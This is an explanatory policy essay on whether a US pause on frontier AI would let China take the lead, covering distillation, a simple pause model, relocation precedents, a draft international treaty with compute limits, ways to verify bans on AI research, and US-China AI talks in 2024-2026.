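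Catching up is easier than taking the lead, and Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and that export controls made compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese developers have responded by working on efficiency. This work helps them now and would help them even more if they had to advance without American models to learn from.

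It's also unclear how hard China would try to take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and would accept being a year or two behind if they could put AI into robots, drones and factories faster. But they might change their minds if the United States stopped and gave them a chance to take the lead.

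### Would slowing American companies slow Chinese ones?

Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would too, because there would be less worth copying. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They may also steal methods or the models themselves.

This argument assumes that copying accounts for a large part of Chinese progress. Anthropic similarly says that distillation and evasion of export controls have let China follow closely, and that stopping both might secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Astral Codex Ten suggests that smuggled chips and stolen advances can keep China one or two years behind instead of four or five. These are guesses, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors.

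A simple calculation shows how much depends on copying. Suppose American developers stop for T months and Chinese developers are g months behind. The Chinese developers can reach the American level at their usual speed, since the existing American models are still there to copy. After that they have nobody to follow. If a share d of their usual speed came from copying, they continue at 1 − d of that speed. By the end of the pause, they will have moved past the old frontier by

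(T − g) × (1 − d)

months of normal progress. For a pause of twelve months, the results are:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying (d) | Chinese developers 3 months behind | Chinese developers 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |

Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced by twelve months, so the pause would delay the world's most capable AI by three to six months even if Chinese developers copied nothing. If China started three months behind and half its progress depended on copying, the delay would be seven and a half months, but China would end the year in the lead. That result may appeal to people who mainly fear AI itself, but not to those who mainly fear Chinese power.

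Nobody has measured d, and it wouldn't stay fixed, because Chinese companies that could no longer copy would put more of their own people and chips into research.

Whether work continues in another country also depends on the design of the American rule. SB 27's proposed delay, for example, would apply only to a developer's own research, so a Chinese company could distill a newly released model and immediately use the result in its research. Chinese readers would also have access to the safety research that Lifland and colleagues want companies to publish, although some of it might make Chinese models safer.

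A US slowdown could free up chips for China, because exporters of Nvidia's H200 could more easily certify that American buyers had enough supply. But the US government could still refuse the export licences, and Chinese demand may be low. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

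Better security would make a pause safer for the United States. If the American lead grew to twelve months, as Anthropic hopes, a one-year pause would let China catch up but not get ahead. Anthropic wants the lead mainly as a strategic advantage, though it also thinks a lead would help in safety discussions with Chinese experts.

### Do researchers and companies move?

No country has yet stopped its frontier developers from training models, so the evidence on relocation is indirect.

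Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of computing that moved because of a ban. China had over 40% of the world's mining power when it cracked down in the spring of 2021. The University of Cambridge estimates that the American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. China's share apparently fell to zero, but was back above 20% within months as miners worked in secret. Mining machines are much easier to move than a frontier data centre, which needs fast connections between thousands of chips.

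AI companies have sometimes moved too. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, apparently in part to escape US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and the Chinese government responded by reviewing whether the deal broke its export and investment rules. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training clusters to leave behind.

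Mild rules don't seem to drive developers out. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, could push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The weaker SB 53 is now in force, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California. In Europe, companies have more often withheld products than moved their research. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a rule like SB 27, which would burden them far more.

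American stem cell scientists who faced funding limits after 2001 often found foreign partners rather than emigrating. AI researchers might do the same, since they can work with colleagues abroad over the internet.

Governments can make it harder to move research abroad. The United States controls chip exports and has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since 2025. In 2022 it barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and some of them left their jobs in China as a result. A similar rule for AI research would be harder to write, because a researcher can carry a useful idea in their head.

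A developer moving abroad to avoid a US rule would probably go to a friendly country with cheap power, not to China. American companies can already equip data centres in Brazil and the Gulf. Congress could cap their computing worldwide, but a company that also moved its ownership and staff might escape the cap.

### What would an agreement have to cover?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence development until it is safe, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and other states would join. The researchers think an agreement between only those two would eventually fail, because the next country could catch up in a couple of years.

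The treaty would limit training by compute:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, it is free of both.

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training models with 10^24 operations or more, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. They set their limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal under the ban. People could still use existing models.

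Under the treaty, as in Barnett's strict system, states would track chips and keep any group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 useful operations per second each, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A secret project of that size could therefore train small models but not large ones.

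Algorithmic progress would weaken these limits too, unless the treaty also restricted research. Even at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10^24 operations would match one of today's runs of 10^26 in a little over four years. A single breakthrough can weaken the limits with much less warning. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, but would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

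States that broke the rules or refused to join would first face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, treaty members could take stronger steps to disrupt a dangerous project, which is a serious drawback. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if countries restrain each other's AI by threatening sabotage, but low under a coordinated halt. The low rating seems optimistic if enforcement might include attacks on data centres.

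Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, delay useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also saw no political will for it in 2025. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control agreements often have.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes regulating frontier training instead of banning it. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check each country's rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

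Access to chips would give most countries a strong reason to join. It may no longer be enough for China, if Bessent is right that China is ordering few American chips because it wants its own. Belfield also admits the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large data centres.

### Can anyone check a ban on research?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Inspectors' work is easier because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and because only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, which is few enough to interview.

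But early experiments need very little compute. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers could have created about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. Under the draft treaty, a group of eight chips could legally be kept outside monitored facilities. Researchers would need more chips to learn whether a method worked at scale, and many promising methods fail that test. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to catch researchers trying to use a discovery than making one.

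Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them prevent violations or encourage compliance rather than detect anything.

| Target | Mechanisms | Example | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Reward and protect whistleblowers | The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone inside has to come forward |
| Known AI developers | 12 | Station auditors inside the company | Resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant | Does nothing about unknown projects |
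| Known chips | 5 | Use software to spot forbidden experiments | Cloud companies detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Covers only monitored chips |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Keep advanced algorithms and data secret | US law automatically classifies nuclear weapon designs | A short description can give away a method |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best way to find secret projects, and automated checks of code and AI use are the best way to monitor known companies. He also recommends reviewing the code used for training runs on monitored chips. An unfamiliar method in that code would probably mean that somebody had done forbidden research.

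Countries with a legal right to inspect may never use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has ever requested one. Political leaders may hesitate to accuse a powerful country without proof, and they may need the inspection to get that proof.

Even imperfect checks could discourage a lot of research, since most companies and scientists obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The remaining risk would depend heavily on who continued the research, since a secret government laboratory could be more dangerous than many scattered academics.

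Automated research would remove one of the inspectors' two advantages. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, but once AI systems can do the experts' work, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors can't interview the model's copies or persuade one to defect. They could monitor AI systems more closely than people, without violating anyone's privacy, but only on chips they know about.

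Governments could try to keep such models from existing. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and testing whether the finished model can do AI research. That would also make the model worse at ordinary programming, one of the main things companies sell.

This is urgent because open-weight models are only slightly behind closed ones. If a closed American model could do most AI research, a downloadable Chinese model might be able to do the same within months, and once people had downloaded it, no treaty could get the copies back.

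### What have the United States and China agreed?

The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese group included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

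Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). They added some detail in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced regular talks on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and a direct channel for AI incidents. The White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. During the visit, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

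Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement, only Xi's statement that the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation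 could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent may have described a real understanding that China chose not to publicise. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Even if both governments honour the understanding, it would not limit how companies develop AI, because it concerns military use.

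The US and China continued to compete throughout their talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to American chips in overseas data centres, and Bessent said the US lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Brookings lists open-weight models, Chinese access to American models, and chip controls as issues the two countries have yet to settle.

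The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues propose as a first step. Neither government has publicly offered to limit training compute or AI research, or to let the other inspect its data centres. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
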